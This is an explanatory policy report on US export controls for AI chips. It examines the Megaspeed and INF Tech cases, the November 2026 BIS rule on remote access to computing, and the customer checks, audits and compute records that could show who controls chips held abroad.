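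When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on 3 December 2026, senators pressed him on what Nvidia knew. They asked about its sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, by then a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). That relationship could have given him information about the customer that Nvidia's sales records lacked, but it does not establish that he knew of any diversion. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

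The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. No charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). BIS listed the company on a finding of "significant risk", a much lower standard than proof of a crime.

| Check | Would it have raised an alarm? | When? |
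|---|---|---|
| Timing check | Not for chips running where Megaspeed had declared them; yes for boxed chips that missed a reporting deadline | Probably by mid-2025 |
| Registry entry | Yes, if officials had compared the chips Megaspeed owned with those in its data centres | When purchases outgrew the data centres, probably by mid-2025 |
| Ownership check | Yes, because the link to 7Road would have prompted questions | At the first large order after the 2023 split |

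The ownership check works much better here than in the Super Micro case, because Megaspeed had a documented Chinese predecessor. The check would have given Aivres or Nvidia a reason to ask who had bought 7Road's stake, though the answer might have been innocent. If the timing check had shown that all its chips were in the right places, Megaspeed would have had strong evidence against the accusation of smuggling, but not against the separate suspicion that it rented the chips to Chinese users.

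### What resale leaves visible

Ordinary trade records show some diversion. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. The average shipment was worth $268,000, only slightly more than Speedmatrix paid for one H100 server. The alleged Super Micro diversions of April and May 2025 were worth 38 times as much as all 50 shipments.

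C4ADS had six months of government records and counted only shipments whose documents explicitly mentioned the chips, so it rightly considers its total an underestimate. The method is best at finding small shipments by people who described the goods truthfully, and would probably miss a large shipment in unmarked boxes with false papers.

A new company with very large orders is easier to spot. Senator Cotton's office noted that Megaspeed's purchases were nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in a year, although the company had existed only since 2023. But many honest neoclouds are also new and place huge orders with borrowed money. If BIS treated every such company as a suspect, it would mostly investigate legitimate businesses.

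Comparing a buyer's orders with its electricity supply would narrow the list. Speedmatrix's four largest orders for H100 and H200 servers total 6,516 machines. If each held eight chips and drew about 10 kilowatts, they would need roughly 65 megawatts, before cooling. The 96-megawatt lease with YTL would have been enough, so this part of Megaspeed's business made sense on paper. A company with the same orders and only 5 megawatts would have to explain where it planned to run its servers. Officials should get the electricity supply figure from the landlord or the electricity company, not from the buyer, because of the false leases alleged in the Super Micro case.

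Sudden transfers can also be informative if someone reports them. Megaspeed's records include a $44 million agreement between its own subsidiaries for 200 H200 servers. Corporate groups often move equipment between subsidiaries for tax or accounting reasons, so a single transfer is weak evidence. BIS would have more reason to look at a company that bought hundreds of servers and passed them within weeks to a firm with no data centre, or one that transferred them shortly before an inspection. A registry would preserve this evidence only if it kept the date of each sale and the names of previous owners.

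Chips that never report are probably the best sign of diversion through a front company. Some chips in any large fleet will normally fail to report, so the regulator should look at the share that are missing. If 980 of the 1,024 chips in Johor had reported within 90 days, the other 44 might warrant an email inquiry. If none had reported, BIS would want to inspect the chips in person.

Chips' failure to respond could change the legal position of the companies that sold them, even though it cannot show who has the chips now. Suppose BIS had told Super Micro in early 2025 that hardly any of Company-1's 2024 servers had ever responded to a landmark. Anyone at Super Micro who approved the next order without a convincing explanation would have found it much harder to deny being aware of a high probability of diversion. A seller several steps up the chain could receive the same warning, even if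 it had never dealt with the last buyer.

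## What does location show when the computing is rented remotely?

When a user rents a chip over a network, the chip's location reveals very little about who that user is. In the original Johor example, where the tenant's parent company is in China, the 1,024 chips stay in their racks and still respond to the Singapore landmark in 4 ms. The landmark times only its own exchange with each chip, not the tenant's traffic, so the reading would be the same whether the tenant's engineers were in Singapore, Shenzhen or Paris.

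Remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them, suits training AI models because most of the data stays inside the building. Engineers log in over an encrypted connection, copy their training data to the neocloud's storage, start the program and collect the results later. Sixty terabytes of text, roughly what a large language model might train on, would take about 13 hours to send over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second. After that, the chips mainly exchange data with one another. A finished model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be sent to Shenzhen over the same line in less than ten minutes, without the chips ever leaving Malaysia.

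Knowing where the tenant's staff are would not establish who controls the computing either. A Beijing company can employ engineers in Singapore, and engineers from a Singapore company can log in while visiting Beijing. Staff can also easily disguise their location with a VPN.

The location reading is still somewhat useful because it shows who could stop the work. If the chips are in Johor, the neocloud can cut off the tenant within minutes, and Malaysian officials can enter the building. American officials would have no such help with chips in Shenzhen. The tenant also loses access to the chips when the contract ends, although it keeps its model.

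### Renting onward

A tenant can also sublet its capacity. Suppose the neocloud's tenant is instead a Singapore company with no Chinese owners. It rents all 128 servers for a year, keeps 28 and sublets the other 100 to a company in Shanghai by creating accounts for the Shanghai company's engineers. The neocloud's contract names the Singapore company, which pays its bills on time. If the neocloud investigated its tenant's ownership, it would find nothing wrong.

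Subletting rented computing obscures who is using the chips, much as reselling hardware does, but it happens much faster. Reselling servers usually involves a shipment, an invoice and perhaps a customs filing, while a sublet needs only a new account and can last for an afternoon. Subletting is often innocent, since companies that have committed to more computing than they need will try to sell the spare hours. The neocloud could require its tenant to name every sub-tenant, but it would know only what the tenant chose to tell it.

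Some customers further down the chain pay only to send questions to a model that the tenant runs. These customers use computing power in Johor but do not choose the model, so the tenant remains in control of the chips. A sub-tenant that uploads its own training program, however, has taken control of the chips it uses. Both kinds of use look like encrypted traffic from outside the data centre.

### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

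In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a rental of this kind in Indonesia. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, according to Tom's Hardware. The start-up gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips operated by a company in Jakarta.

PC Gamer reports that Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the Silicon Valley server builder that also took Megaspeed's orders, and that Aivres sold 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for around $100 million. Each rack was Nvidia's GB200 model, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat bought the racks after securing INF Tech as a customer. That suggests INF Tech had more influence than a tenant that rents whatever a neocloud has available, although Indosat still owned the racks and could presumably rent them to someone else later.

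Inspur, which the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. That is below the Affiliates Rule's 50% threshold, so the stake alone would not have restricted Aivres even while the rule was in force.

Tom's Hardware places the chips' operator in Jakarta, though PC Gamer writes that the chips "made their way to China". If Tom's Hardware is right, the Chinese company INF Tech received computing power, not the chips themselves. A location check would have correctly passed all 2,304 chips, and a registry would have correctly listed Indosat as their owner. Both records could have been accurate without naming INF Tech.

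Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The headquarters test applied to Indosat, which received the chips. INF Tech only used them, so its own headquarters did not matter.

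### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring protections for remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. (Both documents say "super intelligence" where most people would say AI, following an executive order.)

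The rule does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Instead, it attaches a condition to the chip. A company needs a licence to export AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that all of the following are true:

- the chips are going to a data centre, in whatever country;
- the data centre will provide direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power, which the rule sets at more than 12,000,000 TPP;
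- the computing is for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

BIS will consider applications case by case, so a licence is possible. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restriction as one on data centres in embargoed countries. But the rule's text covers customers from those countries, even if the data centre is in Jakarta or Frankfurt.

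The condition also applies after the chips arrive, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. If the neocloud in Johor rented to Malaysian banks for two years and then signed the tenant with the Chinese parent, the new contract could require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the duty falls on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", so the leasing company and the neocloud could each assume the other is responsible. The neocloud is the more sensible applicant because it chooses the tenants.

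Morrison Foerster points out that the rule applies whether or not the company that has the chips took part in the original export. The leasing company therefore could not defend itself by saying it had never dealt with Nvidia. A re-exporter also could not rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content, so building the chips into a foreign-made server would not exempt them.

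### Counting to 12 million

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. For a modern AI chip it is roughly:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number**

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so 760 H100s are enough to cross the threshold of 12,000,000. A GB200 chip has a TPP of about 40,000 by Nvidia's published performance figures, so 301 are enough.

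| Rental | Chips | Total TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 H100 servers | 752 | 11.9 million | No |
| 95 H100 servers | 760 | 12.01 million | Yes |
| The 100 servers sublet to Shanghai | 800 | 12.6 million | Yes |
| All 128 servers in Johor | 1,024 | 16.2 million | Yes |
| Four GB200 racks | 288 | 11.5 million | No |
| INF Tech's 32 racks | 2,304 | 92 million | Yes |

The Johor tenant is 35% over the threshold, and a rental like INF Tech's would be more than seven times over. But the Johor tenant could get under it by giving up 34 of its 128 servers.

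The threshold limits a tenant's computing speed but not its total computation. If 752 H100s averaged 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is close to the 10^25-operation training run that Shavit's inspection system was meant to catch, though far below what the largest models of 2026 require. The rule would therefore mostly delay a developer who is willing to wait.

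A tenant could also try to stay under the threshold by splitting a rental between sites, but the rule counts the computing in "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A neocloud running 600 H100s in Johor and 600 in Jakarta as one service would have to count all 1,200. It is less clear what happens if the tenant itself spreads a training run across sites belonging to two unrelated neoclouds. Neither neocloud would be over the threshold, and they might not know about each other.

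It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all such customers together. The rule's background section refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Each uses about 1.6 million TPP, but together they use 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to comment on both the threshold and how computing is totalled, and suggest that operators of several sites consider serving Chinese customers separately from other customers.

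Location checks and registries can help BIS work out how much computing power a data centre could supply. If a registry listed 500 H100s at an isolated data centre and location checks placed them all there, the centre could not supply 12 million TPP from those chips, whoever its tenants were. BIS could then concentrate on larger sites, where it would still need to find out who the tenants were.

### The customer's parent

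The rule depends mainly on where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which the Singapore landmark cannot show. For example, a tenant owned by a family in Singapore and a tenant owned by a company in Shenzhen could each rent all 128 servers in Johor. The chips, the building, the neocloud and every signal time would be identical, but only the Shenzhen-owned tenant's rental would need a licence.

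As with resales, a server builder that doesn't know who will rent its machines a year later is not liable under the knowledge standard. The neocloud, however, negotiates directly with the tenant and can ask for a chart of its corporate group. The rule requires data centres to look into their customers' ownership and control, so a neocloud that chose not to ask would struggle to argue that it didn't know who controlled the tenant.

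Subletting weakens this arrangement. The phrase "direct or indirect access" is broad enough to include the Shanghai company that sublets 100 servers from the Singapore tenant. But the neocloud has knowledge of the sublet only if it finds out or ignores signs of it. If the tenant hides the sublet well, the neocloud may have broken no rule. The tenant knows who is using the servers, but it neither owns nor operates the data centre. Prosecutors would have to argue that the tenant was the "other party making the transfer", although it never possessed a chip.

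One exception to the licence requirement depends on what the chips are used for, which is even harder to observe. It covers "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers. BIS exempts these systems because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. Many large Chinese internet companies run them and also train advanced models, sometimes on similar chips. Suppose the Johor tenant said that 300 of its 1,024 chips were used only for recommending products. If those did not count towards the total, the remaining 724 would come to 11.4 million TPP, just under the threshold. To test the claim, an official would need to know what the chips were computing, which even the tenant's true name and a complete chart of its owners would not reveal.

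### Rentals that had already begun

Data centres that were already supplying this much computing to such customers before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a neocloud that hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but a much weaker one to a company that plans to run its present chips until they wear out.

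BIS has been similarly cautious about switching off chips already in use. When it confirmed in May 2026 that the headquarters test still applied, it said data centres that might have received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports.

The legal status of old rentals is disputed. Wiley believes that US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access before the new rule. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier deployments that served companies from China and the other embargoed countries. A data centre that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about a rental it may have believed was lawful. Before making that admission, operators could reasonably want to know how BIS would treat it.

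### Five countries under licence

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A repeat of Indosat's purchase would now need a licence both because the racks would go to Indonesia and because INF Tech would use them.

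The exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or parent depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). It does not apply to the rule on remote access. An American cloud company could bring 1,024 H100s into Singapore without a licence, but would need one if it knew it would rent them all to a company from Shenzhen.

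The exemption relies on the buyer's parent being what it appears to be. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia was still selling its most advanced chips to companies that appeared to be American-owned but were controlled by Chinese entities. Nvidia reportedly listed some of them as "preferred" or "elite" partners. If CBS News is right, an American parent is poor evidence of American control, and the exemption would let such buyers take chips to Malaysia and only have to report it to BIS.

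### Arguments about the rule

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones, and its case on this point is good. Before November, a Beijing company needed a licence to put 1,024 chips in its own building in Johor but could rent the same number from a nearby neocloud without one. That distinction made little sense if the purpose is to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers.

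A reasonable objection is that renting is safer than selling, because a neocloud can cut off a tenant that breaks the rules, yet the government has been approving sales to China. Kenyon estimates that it approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, about 390 times the number INF Tech rented. A supporter of the rule could answer that the approved Nvidia chips were H200s, which are less advanced than the Blackwell chips in Jakarta, and that BIS can attach conditions to a sale. Even so, a policy that permits sales and restricts rentals needs more explanation than BIS has given. The option of a licence for remote access could reduce the inconsistency if BIS grants such licences on terms comparable to those for sales.

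Critics have also questioned how the government made the rule. Johnson reports that Commerce issued it without prior notice and comment, using a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies. The practice was already known, since the press had described INF Tech's rental a year earlier. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS's licensing officers will have to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system, terms that BIS did not choose.

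The rule also puts pressure on governments. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status under US export rules. Malaysia, for example, would then have reasons of its own to ask who rents the chips in Johor. It might also resent having to enforce an American rule on its territory, since renting computing power to a Chinese company may be legal under Malaysian law.

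### The Remote Access Security Act

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for BIS's chip controls, to cover cases where a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location. It is not one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill.

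The bill would still matter even though BIS now has a rule. The rule applies only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad. If Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, none of those things happens, so a Shenzhen company that rents them appears to fall outside the rule. The bill would let BIS cover that rental. BIS would also no longer need to argue that a new tenant in Johor amounts to a "transfer" of chips that have not moved, a claim that a neocloud might well contest in court.

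### The first weeks

The first visible effect of the tighter controls was on shipments. On 27 November, Almira (2026), in *Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN*, reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to hold back servers bound for Indonesia and three other South-East Asian countries. Nvidia evidently took the controls seriously, but a pause in deliveries affects only new chips. A Chinese tenant already using servers in Johor would not notice it. Nvidia later demanded that foreign neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence, which will provide data on how busy those servers are, but not the tenants' names.

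Better evidence should come from what data centres do before 17 February. Some may apply for licences, and others may end or shrink their contracts with Chinese customers. Shrinking a contract to 94 H100 servers would be legal if the tenant really used no more than that. But if many tenants ended up renting that number, BIS would have reason to ask whether their parent companies were renting the rest elsewhere under other names.

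## Which other records could show who controls the chips?

To trace the 1,024 chips in Johor to the Chinese parent that decides what they compute, BIS would need records about the neocloud's customer as well as the chips. Four kinds could help: checks on buyers and tenants, audits of those checks, audits of how much computing each customer received, and records of payments and loans. Sellers, neoclouds and banks already hold much of this information.

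In a study IAPS first published in August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald rated the first three, along with a simpler check of whether a customer's line of business fits its declared use of the chips. They based the ratings on their judgement rather than on tests. A "medium" rating means a method provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. A "low" rating means an adversary with moderate resources could defeat it alone.

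| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | Yes | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those checks | Something similar is | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business checks | Something similar is | Low | Not invasive |
| Computing audits | No | Medium | Relatively invasive |

They did not rate payment records separately, although computing audits use billing records. They rated signal timing as highly effective, but showing where a chip is is easier than showing who controls it. Distance prevents a chip that has moved to Shenzhen from replying to a signal from Singapore within 4 ms, but no physical limit prevents a tenant from giving a false account of who is behind it.

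### Checking buyers and tenants

Exporters' ordinary know-your-customer (KYC) checks mostly collect a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and accounts. For sales that BIS defines as high-risk, enhanced checks would also collect shareholdings, directors' names, the intended use and the data centre's address. The exporter would screen the customer against five US government lists, including the Entity List, then upload a signed form to an online platform. BIS would have to build this platform, which could use language models to review much of the paperwork.

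The seller holds the resulting file, which links a customer's name to its owners, managers, site and declared purpose. In Johor, the useful file would be the one the neocloud holds on its tenant, not the one the reseller holds on the leasing company. Avellar and Grunewald designed the enhanced checks for chip exporters, but suggested that cloud companies could do line-of-business checks if BIS began to regulate remote access, which it did in November. Morrison Foerster now advises data-centre operators to reassess their customer checks and contracts.

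A check can fail because the customer lies. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. The complaint alleges that Gong's co-conspirators obtained Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who buy on someone else's behalf, and falsely said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Even a thorough check on a straw purchaser might have found only a real, American-owned company.

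The file also goes out of date. Avellar and Grunewald describe enhanced KYC as a screen before export that cannot serve as continuing monitoring. A neocloud is better placed than an exporter to keep the file current, because it deals with its tenant every month and can repeat the check when the contract comes up for renewal or someone else starts paying the bills.

Checking a buyer's line of business is a crude test, but it can expose some front companies. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an indictment alleging that four people used a Florida company called Janford Realtor to buy chips for China. The company never took part in a property deal, and 400 Nvidia A100s allegedly reached China. An estate agent buying data-centre chips would have given any supplier good reason to stop the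 sale. But a check does little if the person responsible for it wants the sale to go through, and prosecutors allege that the supplier, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, was one of the conspirators.

### Auditing the checks

Independent audits are meant to catch sellers that skip their checks or avoid learning awkward facts. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, an auditor accredited by BIS would review the seller's files and report the results in a standard machine-readable format. BIS's platform would compare the reports with export licences and shipment records, and flag any large customer that had no KYC report.

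Avellar and Grunewald don't specify a reporting threshold, but suppose BIS required a report for every customer that bought at least 500 chips in a year. If the shipment records showed 1,024 chips going to the leasing company and the reseller had filed no report, the platform would flag the omission. If three front companies bought 341 or 342 chips each, each would fall below the threshold, and the platform would miss them unless it could link them.

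The audit file links a seller's checks to its shipments, but it adds little about the customer. Even if an auditor confirms that the neocloud asked who owned its tenant, recorded a plausible answer and followed up any warning signs, the answer may still be false.

BIS does not yet accredit auditors to look for diverted exports, but IAPS set out a plan for this in March 2026. Grunewald explains in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers of certain goods would have to hire an accredited auditor. BIS could make this a condition of a licence, or waive the licence requirement for exports that an approved auditor oversees. The auditors could be large accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS, manufacturers or new specialists, and they would compete on price.

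The case for using private auditors is that BIS has too few people. It has one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia and carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that a team of three could start the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 people could run it.

Under the same plan, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That is only 420 visits per million chips over the six months, so the plan must rely on each visit covering a whole site. It also requires auditors to visit larger sites more often. The inspections would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. The Johor chips' share would be about $2,560 a year.

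Grunewald treats this figure as an upper bound because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. But it is only roughly $3,000 per inspection, which might pay for counting servers and testing a few of them. Tracing a tenant's owners through three countries would cost far more.

The plan also creates a conflict of interest because the importer chooses and pays the auditor. The importer could look for a "friendly" one, like the one alleged in the Super Micro case. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that did not carry it out, but it would be harder to punish one that completed every step and resolved every doubt in its client's favour. BIS could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor itself and charging the importer.

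Auditors would need to check people as well as machines. Avellar and Grunewald note that a Super Micro defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They propose requiring companies to name their representatives in advance so that inspectors can verify who is showing them around.

### Measuring each customer's computing

A computing audit adds up how much work a neocloud's chips did for each customer. The neocloud holds the evidence: logs that show which chips it assigned to which account, bills, and measurements of how hard the chips worked. Twice a year it would send totals to BIS or an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald give this formula:

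**computing used = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips**

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose each of the 1,024 chips in Johor can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the tenant uses them at 40% utilisation for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

**10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,024 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations**

At that rate, the tenant would need about 283 days to reach 10^25 operations, the size of the training run in Shavit's inspection example.

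The number of chips and the hours are fairly easy to establish, because the tenant pays for them and would dispute an inflated bill. Utilisation is harder to establish. At 30% the total falls to 0.8 × 10^24, and at 50% it rises to 1.3 × 10^24. If the neocloud cannot measure utilisation, it could assume a standard figure or estimate the work from the chips' power consumption. A standard figure would give the same total whether the tenant trained a model day and night or left its chips idle for half the month.

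The auditor must also know which number format the tenant used. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and nearly twice that with 8-bit numbers, so the same bill could represent almost double the operations.

The November rule limits capacity rather than total computing. The same logs would still help enforce it because they record how many chips each account had at once.

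As with the capacity limit, a tenant could avoid attention by dividing its work among cloud companies. If it rented 512 chips from each of two neoclouds, each company would report about 5.3 × 10^23 operations for the month. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think that cloud companies would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The companies would also need reliable customer checks, since two accounts in different names look like two customers until someone finds that they have the same parent company.

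Even an exact count of operations does not show what the tenant used them for. The tenant could have used 1.1 × 10^24 operations on one large model, on hundreds of small experiments or on answering questions from the public. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing, so a small total does not rule them out.

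G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has announced plans to build similar tracking into its own data centres. Its assurance framework is supposed to provide continuous information about where its American AI chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also intends to use cryptography to track computing across its clusters.

So far these are intentions. G42 distinguishes them from the secure environment in which its American chips will operate. That environment, which G42 developed under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments, includes staff screening, access controls and activity logs. If the tracking works, cryptography could make usage records difficult to alter later. It could not establish that a customer gave its real name when opening an account, and G42 would be reporting on its own business unless someone independent could examine the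 records.

### Payments and loans

Payment records link the sending and receiving accounts, which is useful because a hidden controller usually has to pay for the chips somehow. The neocloud has its invoices and receipts, and banks can see earlier transfers. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* explains that a bank that finances trade may also hold customers' end-use certificates and export documents. Such a bank may also have messages that identify the other parties to a transaction.

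*FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) introduced a key term for American banks to use when they report suspected evasion of US export controls. Investigators can search for the term to find those reports among the many that concern other crimes.

Payments have featured in chip export cases. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. In the Janford case, prosecutors allege that more than $3.89 million came from China and have charged the defendants with money laundering as well as export offences.

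Shipping papers would have been less reliable evidence of who controlled the chips, because Hsu and others had falsified theirs to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes similar allegations that Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, used false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

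A payment from China is weak evidence of control by itself. A Chinese venture fund may own 10% of a Singapore start-up without knowing what the start-up's engineers are training, and a customer in Shanghai may be paying in advance for ordinary software. Conversely, a controller can send money through several companies so that the last transfer comes from a reputable bank in Singapore. Bank transfers rarely identify individual chips, so investigators have to match them to invoices and contracts.

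Loan agreements can reveal more than transfers because they set out what the lender may demand, such as a veto over tenants. But borrowers and lenders keep them private, and a second, unwritten agreement may matter more.

### From the chip to its controller

Suppose inspectors want to know who used the Johor chips for a month of training in April. They would need to connect six pairs of facts, all for the same dates.

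| Link | Best evidence | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to site | Signed replies to a nearby landmark, confirmed by a visit | Landmark operator and inspectors | Somebody copied the chip's key, or inspectors saw a replica |
| Site to owner | Registry entries and invoices for the chips there | Registry keeper and reseller | The owner did not report a sale |
| Owner to operator | Lease | Leasing company and neocloud | A side agreement gave another company control of the servers |
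| Operator to tenant | Rental contract and logs of assigned chips | Neocloud | The tenant secretly sublet the servers |
| Tenant to payer | Bills and bank transfers | Neocloud and banks | The money passed through an intermediary |
| **Payer to controller (weakest)** | Company records, loan terms, instructions to staff | Tenant, its parent and lenders | The payer had no say, or hid who did |

In the original example, the neocloud's logs show that all 128 servers were assigned to the Singapore tenant throughout April. The tenant pays the bill with money from its parent, which is named in the tenant's company records. The parent therefore had the means to give the orders. To show that it did, the inspectors would need evidence such as a project plan, a message telling the engineers which model to train, or testimony from one of them.

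The last link, to whoever decides what a chip computes, is the weakest because nobody has to keep a standard record of it. Records of ownership and payment are the usual substitutes. They can corroborate each other if they come from independent sources, such as a company register and a bank. Even together they may not show who has control, because a parent company can own a subsidiary and pay its bills while letting the subsidiary's engineers decide what to run.

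Investigators should concentrate on this link, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first five links are each 95% likely to be right, the last is 60% likely to be right, and their errors are independent. The whole chain then has about a 46% chance of being right (0.95^5 × 0.6). Improving the location check from 95% to 99% would raise that chance to 48%, while improving the last link from 60% to 80% would raise it to 62%.

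The tenant's logs and bills also matter because they expire first. Inspectors can often work out a chip's owner and site later, but a neocloud may delete its records of which account used which server. Even a perfect registry would not recover April's logs if they were gone by the time inspectors arrived in December.

### Leads, licences and proof

An investigator needs little evidence to start asking questions. If an unfamiliar company in Hong Kong suddenly began paying the Johor tenant's bills, that would be a good lead, though there might be an innocent explanation. So would a tenant that called itself a small design studio but used 1,024 chips day and night. BIS could then ask for the contract, repeat the ownership check or send an auditor.

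Refusing a licence takes more evidence than opening an inquiry but less than a conviction, because BIS is judging a future risk. Suppose the neocloud applied to import another 1,000 chips and could not explain who funded its largest tenant. BIS could reasonably refuse until it got an answer, without proving that the tenant broke any rule. It should be more cautious about refusing if its only evidence is a payment from China or a missing document, since honest companies would often fail such a test. BIS could also grant the licence on condition that the neocloud lets an auditor see its logs.

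To prove that the parent ran a particular forbidden job, investigators would have to establish what the chips computed and who was responsible. A criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The six links mostly concern responsibility, so even if all of them held, the parent could say that its subsidiary had spent April running a permitted recommendation system.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could account for its chips' work under an international agreement. The data centre would keep a register of every job, and inspectors would re-run parts of some jobs to check that the descriptions were accurate. The data centre would then try to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. The chips in Johor provide 737,280 chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors had confirmed jobs that used 700,000 of them, the other 37,280 could have supplied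 only about 5 × 10^22 operations at 40% utilisation.

The re-runs need a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak the code or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also discuss recognising training from outside signs such as power consumption, but expect this to be difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to disguise the training. Inspectors would do better with temporary access to the code, because they could then learn what signs known jobs produce on those chips.

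Limiting the connections between chips would reduce the need for such evidence. In one version that Scher and Thiergart describe, groups of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. The groups could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train one large model together. The Johor data centre would become eight groups, and inspectors could check the cables and network equipment instead of trying to interpret a month of activity.

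Neither method identifies who gave the order. A successful re-run could show that the Johor chips trained a certain model in April, but the inspectors would still need account records, messages or witnesses to connect that run to the parent in China.

### Cost, privacy and foreign governments

Customer checks are probably the best place to start, because exporters already do them and the information is useful before any chip is shipped. Auditing these checks would add some cost but little intrusion. Computing audits would be much more intrusive, because a neocloud's logs could reveal when a customer was training a new model and roughly how large the model was, which would be valuable information to a competitor.

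Auditing only customers that used more than 500,000 chip-hours in a quarter would exempt most of them. The Johor tenant would still be audited, because 1,024 chips running for 90 days come to 2.2 million chip-hours. A company that rented 200 chips for the whole quarter would use 432,000 and be exempt. Neoclouds could also send each customer's total and verified parent company to an auditor, who would add up the totals for each parent, so that the neoclouds would not have to show one another their customer lists.

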